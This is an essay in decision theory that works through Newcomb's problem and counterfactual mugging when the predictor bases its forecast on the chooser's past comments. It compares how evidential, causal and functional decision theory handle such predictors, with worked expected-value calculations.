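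If she knows her record but not the rule, her choice can still be evidence. Suppose Omega has watched many people with records like hers and forecasts that she will do whatever most of them did. She has no idea what that was. She thinks it equally likely that 90 percent of them took one box and that only 10 percent did. If she considers herself a typical member of the group, her own choice is a sample of its behaviour. Taking one box makes it 90 percent likely that most of the others did so too, and therefore that her box is full. Taking both makes it only 10 percent likely. On average she can expect

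one box: $1,000,000 × 0.9 = $900,000

both boxes: $1,000,000 × 0.1 + $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, although she remembers every word she has written. A much weaker link would be enough. If the two possibilities were that 51 percent or 49 percent of the group took one box, her choice would shift the probability of a full box by two percentage points, which is 20 times the shift needed at Newcomb's stakes. The equation for screening off fails in these cases because her act gives her information about the rule. The objection in the thread therefore depends on the unstated assumption that she knows what Omega infers from her comment. She may not know this, because a suspicious Omega might take an eager "I would pay" as a sign of bluffing.

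If she knows neither the record nor the rule, she can rely only on how well Omega has predicted other people's choices. With a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. She also takes one box if she knows that Omega looks for the comment but she has completely forgotten whether she ever posted it, because her choice is then evidence about whether she did.

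Most people's memories are somewhere in between, and a small doubt is enough to keep an evidential decision theorist one-boxing. Suppose that about half of all people wrote the comment, as in the example, and that her memory alone puts the odds that she wrote it at 3,750 to 1. Since the comment is four times as common among one-boxers as among two-boxers, taking one box multiplies these odds by 4, and taking both divides them by 4. The chance that she never wrote the comment is then about 1 in 15,000 if she takes one box and about 1 in 940 if she takes both. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, which is the threshold, so she should take one box unless she is more than about 99.97 percent sure of what she wrote.

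Doubts about Omega's method have a similar effect. If she remembers her comment perfectly but thinks there is one chance in 500 that Omega simulates everyone without error, her choice shifts the probability of a full box by 0.2 percentage points, and an evidential decision theorist takes one box. The objection holds for someone certain of the facts, but with a million dollars at stake against a thousand, few people would be certain enough for it to apply.

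### Paying not to look

A woman who has forgotten whether she wrote the comment could look it up before choosing, but as an evidential decision theorist she would rather not. She knows that once she has looked, she will take both boxes whatever she finds. If looking and then taking both is as bad a sign as taking both in general, she expects about $201,000 from looking and $800,000 from staying ignorant and taking one box. She would therefore pay up to about $599,000 to avoid looking.

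Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar case called Optional Newcomb, in which experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the person pays them $1. An evidential decision theorist pays, which looks like a good example of the "irrational policy of managing the news" that David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending. Isaacs and Levinstein are more lenient, because the payment prevents the person from later making a choice she already regards as bad. That defence is weaker when Omega forecasts by reading comments, because its forecast would have been the same even if she were going to look.

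They think Lewis's charge does hold in a different case. Captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner if it lands tails. They then show him a coloured light twice, erasing his memory after the first time. Each light is red 90 percent of the time on tails and 10 percent of the time on heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red, and he is certain he will choose the same way each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 percent chance of torture. If he does pay, he may already have rigged the light he sees, so it is weaker evidence and the chance of torture seems lower. An evidential decision theorist pays, although paying only makes his evidence worse. A causal decision theorist and a follower of FDT keep the money.

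Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on disputed views about how to reason when you don't know which round it is. But if they are right, a choice can be evidence about a settled fact without that evidence being a good reason to make the choice. Two-boxers argue the same about a woman who takes one box because doing so suggests that she once posted a favourable comment.

### Introspection in place of a record

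An evidential decision theorist might reach the two-boxer's conclusion without looking up her record. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells developed an argument of this kind, now known as the *tickle defence*, to show that EDT doesn't tell people to give up smoking in cases like Fisher's. A gene can lead someone to smoke only through her beliefs and desires, for instance by giving her a craving (the "tickle"), which she can notice before she decides. The craving is bad news because it suggests that she has the gene. But once she knows about the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence of the gene, so she may as well smoke.

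The same argument seems to apply to Omega. If an inclination to pay led her to write the comment, and she can feel that inclination now, then the inclination screens off her choice, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the comment. She should then refuse to pay, even if she doesn't remember what she wrote.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defended EDT in a 2014 book, accepts this kind of reasoning about smoking. He uses it to argue that realistic medical cases don't separate EDT from CDT, because a sensible follower of either would smoke. He still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent, because the story stipulates that the predictor is reliable, and we can take it to be reliable even about people who have examined their own feelings carefully. An evidential decision theorist like Ahmed doesn't need to resist the comment-reading objection either. If the comment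 is known and the act indicates nothing, he can refuse and still hold that one should take one box when facing a better predictor.

It is less clear that introspection screens off the choice in Omega's case than in the smoking case. Fisher's gene would affect the desires a smoker starts with, but not how she reasons from them. But a person's comment about Omega often results from how she reasons about problems like this one, and the same habits of reasoning will produce her choice. She can't fully observe those habits in advance, because that would include knowing what she will conclude. Reaching a conclusion therefore gives her new evidence about her past. Acting on it adds none, because she already knows what she will do.

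Because of the stakes, the tickle defence also requires introspection to account for nearly all of the comment-reader's discrimination, which is 60 points. Suppose it accounts for 99 percent, so that among people with the same feelings, one-boxers are only 0.6 points more likely than two-boxers to have written the comment. That is still six times the threshold in Newcomb's problem, so an evidential decision theorist would take one box. In the mugging, the threshold is a full point, so she would refuse.

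### Choosing, or finding out what one will choose

Jeffrey came to suspect that Newcomb problems aren't real decisions. When someone makes a decision, he argues in *Decision*, leaning towards an act as she deliberates makes her think she is more likely to perform it, but doesn't change her view of what would follow from each act. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem tend to include too much information for this. They specify both how strongly her act indicates the forecast and how strongly the forecast indicates her act, and together these figures settle how likely she is to perform the act.

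The comment-reader illustrates his point. Of the payers, 80 percent wrote the comment, compared with 20 percent of refusers. Of those who wrote it, 80 percent would pay, compared with 20 percent of the others. If she believes that all four figures apply to her, Jeffrey's formula gives the odds that she will pay as

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1

She must therefore think herself exactly 50 percent likely to pay, both when she begins to deliberate and when she has almost finished. A smoker who agrees with Fisher is in a similar position. Jeffrey writes that the smoker is not so much making up her mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up".

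She can escape by giving up some of the figures as she deliberates. If she keeps the first pair, then as she becomes surer that she will pay, she must also become surer that she wrote the comment. She would then be treating her payment as if it caused the comment, which is strange when the comment is a month old. If she keeps the second pair, her probability of paying can't rise above 80 percent unless she thinks she can depart from the pattern, in which case the figures no longer describe her. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the people in the sample also thought hard before choosing, and the figures still held. But this reply is good only if she has no special reason to think she differs from them, and having just read the objection and found it convincing might be such a reason.

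Jeffrey had earlier tried a different fix for EDT. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed choosing only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives, assuming you have finally decided on it. The test treats deciding on an act and performing it as separate events, since something might intervene between them.

Suppose she has decided to take one box from the comment-reader. Given that decision, the box is 80 percent likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $801,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, the box is 20 percent likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $200,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, so she can stand by her decision.

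The test gives the same verdict about a very accurate predictor, as long as its forecast matches her decision rather than what she does afterwards. If Omega can foresee even a last-second change of mind, the verdict no longer follows, because a woman who decided on one box and then took both would probably find the opaque box empty. Jeffrey's test is most secure for a comment-reader, whose forecast stays the same however often she changes her mind.

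Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that a ratifiability requirement would probably stop the prisoner from paying to rig the light, but they are sceptical, partly because such requirements sometimes forbid every option. This happens in one bet designed as an objection to causal decision theory.

### A bet against causal decision theory

The causal decision theorist gives the right answer about the comment-reader without considering what her choice is evidence of. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two situations in which ignoring that evidence costs her money.

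A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box the buyer was expected to leave. Since the buyer can take only one box, at least one contains $3. A buyer who follows causal decision theory treats the contents as settled. Her probabilities that each box contains $3 must add up to at least 100 percent, so she must consider at least one box 50 percent or more likely to contain the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys it.

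Suppose the seller correctly predicts 75 percent of purchases. Then only a quarter of the boxes that people buy contain anything, and buyers average

$3 × 0.25 − $1 = −$0.25

The seller profits if she correctly predicts more than two-thirds of purchases. An evidential decision theorist keeps her dollar because choosing a box is evidence that it is empty. None of the three options is ratifiable, because if the buyer has decided on one box, the other looks better, and if she has decided on neither, both are probably full.

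The two-boxer's usual excuse in Newcomb's problem is that Omega gave one-boxers better options and she made the best of hers. That excuse isn't available to this buyer, who could have walked away and lost nothing.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses the second situation, in which the buyer can first pay $0.20 to avoid hearing the offer. A causal decision theorist who knows herself well expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays. She loses $0.20 for certain, when she could have kept it by declining to pay and then declining to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices over time that each seem right to the person making them but together guarantee a loss.

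Now suppose the seller is a record-reading predictor, and the buyer knows both her own record and the seller's rule. She can work out which box the seller expected her to buy, so she buys a different one, which is certain to contain $3, and makes $2. Causal and evidential decision theorists both do this, so the seller loses money on every sale and the bet fails to exploit CDT. The seller also can't predict such buyers accurately, because they work out the prediction and then buy a different box.

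The bet still counts against CDT when the buyer knows her record but not the rule, provided she knows that the seller predicts well. The seller may have noticed, for example, that people who write a certain kind of comment prefer the left-hand box. If the buyer knows neither this nor how accurate the seller is, she has no reason to treat her choice as evidence about the boxes, and an evidential decision theorist would buy one too. Both would lose through ignorance, so the loss would not count against CDT. But if she knows that the seller is right about 75 percent of people like her, she has good evidence that any box she picks will be empty, and only a causal decision theorist disregards it. A causal decision theorist therefore loses the bet under much the same conditions in which an evidential decision theorist still one-boxes with a predictor who reads records.

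If the seller's record doesn't reveal how a coin will land, a buyer who tosses one to choose between the boxes gets a full box at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. The seller could prevent this by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she expected to toss a coin.

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a more general argument that shows why knowing the record matters. It applies whenever someone's causal expectations about a decision differ from her evidential ones. A bookmaker lets her bet on the outcome as part of the act itself, and she values this bet by her causal expectations. After she acts, but before she learns anything else, he offers another bet, which she values by her evidential expectations. Suppose a woman facing the comment-reader is undecided and thinks the opaque box is 50 percent likely to be full. The bookmaker sells her a ticket as part of the option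 of taking both boxes. It pays $1 if the opaque box is full, and she considers $0.50 a fair price. Once she has taken both boxes, she thinks the opaque box is only 20 percent likely to be full, so she sells the ticket back for $0.20 and loses $0.30 on the two trades. If she had known her record and the rule, she would have valued the ticket the same before and after choosing, and the bookmaker could not have profited.

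Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* makes a related case against CDT, using a brain scan as the record. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. A person can take either box now, or accept $1,000 to wait five minutes before choosing. A scan five minutes ago indicated which box she would eventually take, and the million went into the other one. A causal decision theorist thinks one of the boxes is at least 50 percent likely to hold the million, so taking that box now seems worth at least $500,000. If she waits, she expects to end up with the box the scan indicated, which is probably empty. She therefore turns down the $1,000 and takes a box now, though that box is probably empty too. If she could read the scan, she would know where the million was, so she would accept the $1,000 and take the million five minutes later.

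## Whether the prediction depends on your way of deciding

The better an evidential decision theorist remembers her comments, the less she learns from her choice about what Omega predicted from them. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) instead wants to know whether Omega would have made a different forecast if her way of deciding had led to a different answer. To find out, she needs to know how Omega reached its forecast.

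### What changes and what stays fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares also use calculators to show what counts as subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so her note causally depends on the display. Subjunctive dependence includes this kind of causation as well as the link between distant calculators working on the same sum. It doesn't include coincidences. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

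A causal decision theorist imagines performing an act, changes whatever the act would affect, and leaves everything else as it is, including Omega's forecast. A follower of FDT imagines her procedure giving a certain answer, changes whatever depends on that answer, and leaves everything else as it is. Each looks for the choice *a* with the highest expected value:

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

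Here "do" means setting one thing directly and updating only what depends on it. FDT(P, G, x) is the procedure's output for someone with beliefs P, a map G of what depends on what, and observations x.

A decision theory's recommendation comes mostly from its map of what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with a version of Fisher's smoking problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. With the labels changed, one table of probabilities describes both problems, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box and gives up smoking. A causal decision theorist can also use one map for both problems, and she takes both boxes and smokes. A follower of FDT needs a different map for each. In Newcomb's problem, the output of her decision procedure determines both her act and, almost always, Omega's prediction. In the smoking problem,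 it determines whether she smokes but not whether she has the lesion. She therefore takes one box and smokes.

An earlier argument by Yudkowsky shows that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by a causal decision theorist's standards. She would sign a binding contract to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, because signing makes the predictor likely to fill the box. She would refuse a contract to give up smoking, because signing would not remove the lesion.

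The map is easiest to draw when Omega runs a faithful simulation. The same procedure then receives the same inputs twice, and its answers can differ only if something malfunctions. With a less faithful model the dependence is weaker, but some of it remains. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a one-boxing forecast rises if her procedure's answer is "one box" instead of "both". By FDT's standard, one-boxing is then better by

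$1,000,000 × d − $1,000

If the simulation gives the wrong answer one time in 100, d is 0.98. One-boxing is better once d exceeds 0.001, and paying in the mugging is better once d exceeds 0.01. The same thresholds apply to a predictor's discrimination, t − f, but an Omega that bases its predictions on nationality can have a discrimination close to 1 while d is zero.

Someone might object that once a follower of FDT knows she will take only the opaque box, she will be almost sure it is full, so she may as well take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can't imagine taking both without imagining that her decision procedure output "both", in which case the opaque box would probably be empty.

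That reply asks her to imagine something impossible, because a procedure's answer to a given question is as necessary as the answer to a sum. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If her procedure had answered "both", the box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars, or anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no theory of such suppositions. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be necessarily false, and that FDT needs only a narrow range of suppositions about predictors. They also say that perhaps the theory's largest open problem is how to work out the map from observation and experiment.

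### Predictors that never consider your reasoning

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the easy case is unusual. He extends his objection about nationality and past conduct to a predictor that paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the chooser's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. This predictor also doesn't run or represent her decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks the same is true of the vast majority of ways to predict someone, and so that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Defenders of FDT could insist that the forecast depends on her decision in some of these cases, but MacAskill writes that FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note" without an account of how to tell when it does.

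The decision trees that forecast people's survey answers so well did not model anyone's deliberation, which supports his claim about what is usual.

Demski suggested responding to MacAskill by simply accepting two-boxing in these cases. In the comments, Demski proposed that some situations are Newcomb problems for an evidential decision theorist but not for a follower of FDT, and that when the method of prediction is very weak, it isn't clear that anyone should take one box. Another reader thought two-boxing was obviously right when nationality settles what is in the box. A third suggested asking how easily you could make the predictor wrong. A Scot can make a predictor that relies on nationality wrong by taking both boxes, but nobody can do the same to a predictor that simulates them faithfully.

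According to MacAskill, the predictor's method never seemed to matter to the case for one-boxing. But much of that case rests on one-boxers ending up richer. Among Scots, two-boxers end up richer, as they do among people who wrote the same comment. So accepting two-boxing is only a small problem for FDT when the prediction is based on nationality. It would be a bigger problem if FDT also had to recommend two-boxing when the predictor is a friend who has known the chooser for 20 years and is hardly ever wrong about her.

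### Tracing why a group behaves as it does

Demski also suggests that there may be some dependence even in the nationality case. Suppose 10 percent of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and it helps explain why one Scottish woman takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box instead, perhaps the others who grew up with the tale would have done so too. Demski concedes that this may be too few people to change what Omega predicts about Scots.

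Whether it is too few depends on Omega's rule. Suppose 70 percent of Scots take one box, and Omega forecasts that each Scot will do what most Scots do. If everyone who knew the tale switched to one box, their share would rise to 80 percent but no forecast would change, so d is zero. If Omega instead fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the switch raises her chance of a full box by 10 points. That is worth $100,000, so she should leave the $1,000.

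It is harder to show that her decision is connected to theirs in the right way. If the fairy tale taught children a way of thinking about bargains, then everyone who still thinks that way is using something like the same procedure. If it only gave them a fondness for shiny things, it resembles Fisher's gene, and a follower of FDT should ignore it. Also, a woman who reasons carefully enough to diagram what depends on what has probably stopped deciding as the tale's other readers do, so her conclusion has little bearing on theirs.

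According to someone who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, you either believe that the predictor uses features you can control by deciding to take one box, or that it uses features you can't, such as where you were born. This settles the nationality case but doesn't help much with past conduct. Nobody can now cause herself to have behaved differently last year. The dispute is over whether she still controls that behaviour in FDT's sense, on the grounds that the same procedure produced it.

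### Reasoning about someone's decision

Soares gives a more ambitious answer, which distinguishes a whole person from the part of her that makes decisions. He imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who couldn't predict what you would draw if someone handed you a pencil but can easily predict how many boxes you will take. In his view, a predictor who reasons accurately about the result of your decision procedure thereby creates another instance of it, even if she simulates nothing else about you. Her prediction then depends on the procedure just as it would if she had simulated you fully.

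This extends FDT's advice well beyond predictors that run simulations. Even the short deduction that a convinced causal decision theorist will refuse to pay counts as an instance of her procedure, because it uses the considerations that settle her choice. But a forecast can be accurate without any reasoning about a procedure, so Soares's answer covers Omicron and not MacAskill's examples.

Soares has another argument that might seem to cover them. He divides any problem with a predictor into the case where the predictor is accurate and the case where it isn't. He says the major decision theories agree on how to combine the cases, so people who disagree with him must disagree about the case where the predictor is accurate. In that case, one-boxers get a million dollars and two-boxers get a thousand.

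Separating the case where Omega is right from the case where it is wrong makes sense with a simulator, because the simulation has either run properly or failed before she chooses. It doesn't make sense with the nationality predictor, because Omega has already forecast that a Scottish woman will take one box, and she makes that forecast accurate by taking one or inaccurate by taking both. If she considers only the case where Omega is right, she has already assumed that she takes one box. A student who considered separately the case where he passes and the case where he fails could conclude in the same way that revising is pointless.

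### Where a regularity becomes a predictor

MacAskill raises a further problem for any theory that treats predictors and mere regularities differently. In his first case, a physical trait, S, tends to make people one-box and also, through some mindless mechanism, tends to put money in the opaque box. A follower of FDT takes both boxes. In the second case, a person replaces the mechanism. She looks for S and puts the money in when she finds it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one box here, because somebody is making a prediction, and he asks why it should matter that the influence of S passes through a person. He then imagines a series of cases in which this person understands less and less of what she is doing, and another in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere in each series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

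Some of FDT's defenders deny that adding a person who makes the prediction reverses FDT's advice. If she only checks for S, her forecast depends on S, and S doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without her. This is right as long as she relies on a known association between S and one-boxing. If she works out how someone with S would think about the boxes, she has started to model that person's reasoning, and FDT's advice can change.

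The other reply is that sudden switches are normal. A traveller choosing between two equally good hotels will change her booking when one price falls a cent below the other. Demski makes the same point about CDT, whose advice can switch when a small change in the set-up alters what causes what.

When the traveller switches, though, she barely cares which hotel she gets. If dependence were all or nothing, one extra atom in S would take a follower of FDT from losing $1,000 by one-boxing to gaining $999,000. The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. If d rises gradually from zero to 1 as S becomes more like a predictor, the advantage of one-boxing also rises gradually, and the advice switches when d passes 0.001, where the two choices are equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they allow that an imperfect model weakens the dependence. But to answer MacAskill,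 they would then need a way to measure d.

### Whether two processes run the same procedure

MacAskill doubts that there is anything to measure. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It might add the numbers and then reverse the sign, or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case it does exactly what ours does. In his view there are only two physical devices, and which calculation each one performs depends on how we choose to read its display. If so, even a simulator runs a person's decision procedure only on some readings, and on others all sorts of things might run it by accident. If some process in the American economy happened to match the procedure step for step, the person would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

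One reader answered that the two calculators match under a simple translation, and that FDT requires only such a match. If she outputs "two-box" and her simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the difference in language doesn't matter, because the pair still leads to an empty box. Another reader proposed that, for FDT's purposes, two processes run the same procedure if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's.

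The test works well on MacAskill's examples. Anyone who sees 7336 on our calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one, and the same rule works for every sum. To find her decision in the American economy, she would have to know it already and then search for some pattern of prices to label with it, so she would learn nothing new from the match. The test leaves the boundary vague, because help comes in degrees and different people will find different translations.

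Demski accepts some vagueness, since reasonable people already assign different probabilities and may also differ about what depends on a procedure. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness consists in running the right computation also needs there to be a fact about which computation a brain is running. So someone who worries on those grounds that Omega's model of her might be a conscious copy can't also hold that whether the model runs her procedure is purely a matter of interpretation. Demski also argued that CDT faces the same difficulty about impossible suppositions, because physics is ultimately mathematics. He withdrew this argument after a reader pointed out that one can imagine changing a physical system's state without changing any mathematics. His more modest point still holds, which is that CDT also needs a map of what depends on what. But researchers have well-tested methods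 for discovering causes and nothing comparable for subjunctive dependence.

### Looking for a usable match

The dispute revived in the summer of 2026, when a philosophy blogger argued that FDT gives no advice in almost any case. A predictor rarely runs the same procedure as the person it predicts, so to use FDT, one must say how one mathematical function would behave if another had a different output. The blogger thinks there is no answer. Asking instead what one would *expect* of one function after learning the other's output brings back the evidential reasoning FDT was meant to avoid, including the advice to give up smoking because of a lesion. Restricting the question to other algorithms also fails. Suppose an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her behaviour now correlates with an algorithm's, so the advice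 is again to give up smoking.

A reader replied that one can sometimes establish a match without statistics. Suppose the same program is written in two languages that are identical except that one swaps capital and small letters. We can prove that translating a program between them never changes what it does, so the two copies must both cooperate or both defect. The proof covers only exact translations, not a brother or a friend who thinks along similar lines.

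Within days, an author with some published work in academic decision theory answered with *pragmatic FDT*, which drops the question of whether two procedures are really the same. A follower of pragmatic FDT starts by working out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own procedure under some translation. If f is her procedure, g is the other process and φ is the translation, they match when

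g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters. For the foreign calculator, φ leaves the sums alone and reverses the sign of the answers. For each match, she asks which answer would serve her best if the other process moved with hers. She gives this the probability p that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world takes no notice of her. If the best answer beats what CDT offers, she adopts it. If not, she follows CDT.

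She checks for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing two programs' code, searching hard for an input on which they disagree, or running a randomised trial of a predictor. A trial could randomly give each player a new argument for taking one box or for taking both, and tell the predictor which argument the player received. A simulator would add the argument to its simulation, so its forecasts would change along with the players' choices. A predictor that tests for a gene would keep making the same forecasts. Such a trial would help to measure d, unlike watching the predictor succeed.

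The theory's author applies it to a range of predictors.

| How the predictor forecasts | Match with her procedure | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a gene that nearly always goes with two-boxing | None | Take both boxes |
| Goes by nationality | None | Take both boxes |
| Is a shrewd person with a good instinct for people | Partial | Usually take both, as the predictor foresees |
| Simulates her | Complete | Take one box |
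| Simulates her, but she can tell when she is the simulation | Complete, but she can exploit it | Take one box if simulated and both if real |

On this account, the switches that trouble MacAskill occur wherever a usable match appears or stops being usable. The rule directly implies the verdicts on the gene and the ordinary simulator, but the other verdicts are less certain.

The shrewd judge is a problem because the rule needs so little. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 100 that the judge's hunch follows her actual decision. Suppose also that the box is otherwise as likely to be full as empty. One-boxing is worth

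$1,000,000 × 0.01 + $500,000 × 0.99 = $505,000

while CDT's choice is worth $501,000. She should take both boxes only if she puts the chance of a real match below 0.2 percent. The strangers who had some success at picking out cooperators after half an hour's talk may have relied partly on faces instead of following the other players' reasoning, but few people could be more than 99.8 percent sure that they relied on nothing else.

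In the last row, the simulator has made a mistake. If the simulated person can tell that she is the simulation, she has information that the original doesn't have, so Omega has not given her procedure the same inputs and can't reliably forecast the original's choice.

The right choice in the nationality case depends on how Omega learned that Scots take one box, which the story doesn't say. Pragmatic FDT argues that even if Scots take one box because they follow something like FDT, the forecast depends on who they are and not on what they decide, so they should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. That is correct if Omega favours Scots for some unrelated reason. But suppose Omega learned its rule by watching earlier Scots who followed FDT. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, those Scots would have taken both, and Omega would have learned to leave the opaque box empty for Scots. A Scot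 who follows FDT should then take one box, even though Omega knows only her nationality.

This follows from a feature of FDT that Schwarz finds objectionable. When a follower of FDT imagines a different answer, she imagines it for everyone who has ever followed FDT in the same situation. Schwarz describes someone deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. Anyone who finds this absurd should hesitate to treat what earlier Scots did as a reason to take one box.

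### When a comment depends on the choice

Suppose a woman who follows FDT wrote "I would pay" a month ago, and Omega forecasts that everyone who wrote those words would pay. She may still reason in much the same way. But the forecast does not necessarily depend on her choice, even if the procedure that produced her comment will also produce her choice.

But the same procedure can give different answers to different questions. She was deciding what to post on a forum when she wrote the comment, and she is deciding whether to hand over $100 when Omega asks for it. Her procedure can easily answer "post that I would pay" to the first question and "refuse" to the second. Knowing that both answers came from the same procedure therefore doesn't show that changing one would change the other.

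They are connected if she wrote the comment by working out what she would do. Suppose that a month ago she imagined Omega asking her for the money, thought the problem through by the same procedure she is using now, and reported her conclusion. She was in the position of the scribe in Paris. Her comment recorded the procedure's answer, which Omega later read. If the procedure's answer to Omega's request were "refuse", she would have written "I would refuse", and Omega would have forecast a refusal. Omega has never modelled her procedure, but the forecast still depends on it because she modelled it herself.

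For this to be true, she must have considered the same problem that she now faces, including the fact that she would remember her comment. She must have reported her conclusion honestly. She must also have learned nothing since that could change the answer. If any of these conditions fails, the comment would have been the same whatever she now concludes. When Omega takes the comment at face value, d is the probability that all three conditions hold. Suppose she treats the conditions as independent. If she gives each a probability of 80 percent, d is about 0.51, far above both thresholds. If she gives each only 20 percent, d is 0.008, which still makes one-boxing the better choice in Newcomb's problem but does not make paying the better choice in the mugging.

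The condition about learning is hardest for someone who is still making up her mind. Suppose she has just come across the argument that she may as well refuse because the comment is already written. If the argument is new to her, it can't have influenced what she wrote a month ago, so d is zero and, under FDT too, she should refuse. If she knew the argument when she wrote the comment, she had to decide then whether it would persuade her when Omega asked. If she knew it would and was honest, she would not have written "I would pay". Soares makes a similar distinction between himself, who has settled on a theory and applies it, and people who are still torn about Newcomb's problem, whose choices depend on much more of their personalities.

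Memory also matters less to a follower of FDT than to an evidential decision theorist, for whom a remembered comment screens off her choice. The follower of FDT can remember every word and still pay, because she doesn't hold the comment fixed when she imagines a different answer. So she has to consider a situation in which she never wrote something she clearly remembers writing. Schwarz would prefer her to suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who refuses. But that supposition is incomplete until she adds how long she has been that kind of agent. If she has been one for more than a month, she would have written a different comment, provided she knew herself and was honest. If she became one this morning, the comment would be the same.

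Suppose instead that she has never written about paying, but her posts make it clear that she follows FDT. Omega could count how many such people have paid in the past, or it could work out for itself what FDT recommends. If it works out the recommendation, its forecast depends on her procedure, in Soares's sense, even though everything it knows about her comes from old posts. An Omega that searches for the words "I would pay" might make the same forecast about her neighbour, who posted them as a joke, but that forecast doesn't depend on his decision.

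Yudkowsky's contract gives a rough check of whether a prediction depends on your way of deciding, without requiring anyone to imagine impossible things. A causal decision theorist who signs the contract is bound to pay if Omega ever asks. If Omega will predict her choice from everything that bears on it, including the contract, she should sign at any time before Omega makes the prediction. If Omega reads only her comments, signing helps only if it changes what she writes, so it won't help once she has posted her last comment.

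## Writing the record: sincerity, bluff and unpredictability

A woman who hasn't yet posted anything about Omega can still influence a forecast that Omega will base on her comments. She can also plan what she will do in front of the boxes, and what she posts needn't match that plan.

### What she says and what she does

Her policy now covers both what she writes and how many boxes she later takes. If Omega believes whatever people write, the four possible policies have these results in Newcomb's problem.

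| She writes | She takes | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| "I would take one box" | One box | $1,000,000 |
| "I would take one box" | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| "I would take both" | One box | $0 |
| "I would take both" | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Her words are worth $1,000,000 and her act only $1,000, so her best policy is to bluff by promising to take one box and then taking both.

Now suppose that Omega believes everyone who claims to be a one-boxer, except for the bluffers it catches. Let d be the chance that it catches a bluffer (not the degree of dependence that d measured for FDT). The average results are then

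sincerity: $1,000,000

bluffing: $1,000,000 × (1 − d) + $1,000

Sincerity is better once d exceeds 0.001, so she should be sincere if Omega catches more than one bluffer in a thousand.

Omega may also doubt people who mean what they say. If it wrongly doubts a sincere one-boxer with probability e, sincerity is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − e), and it beats bluffing when

d − e > 0.001

If Omega disbelieves 30 percent of people at random, it doubts sincere people as often as bluffers, so bluffing is still $1,000 better. Among people who write the comment, 1 − e is the hit rate and 1 − d is the false-alarm rate, so d − e measures how well Omega tells sincere people from bluffers. In the mugging, this difference must exceed 0.01 for sincerity to beat bluffing. Students who talked for half an hour before a prisoner's dilemma managed about 0.3. With an Omega that good, sincerity would be worth almost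 $300,000 more than bluffing.

Even if Omega never catches her, a bluffer gains only $1,000. If she would rather lose $1,000 than keep up the pretence, she does better to be sincere. In the mugging, the expected saving from a successful bluff, calculated before the toss, is only $50.

Once the comment is written, however, someone who knows her record and Omega's rule has a good argument for taking both boxes, whether she follows CDT or EDT. The sincere policy benefits her only if she is someone who won't act on that argument.

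### Comments written for Omega to read

It is easy to write "I would pay". Under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader said he would of course give Omega the $100. Someone then raised the stakes: on heads, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence, and on tails it asks for the murder of 15 people. The reply, in almost the same words, was that one would of course murder 15 people. The second statement takes no more effort to type than the first, and Omega would be unwise to rely on it.

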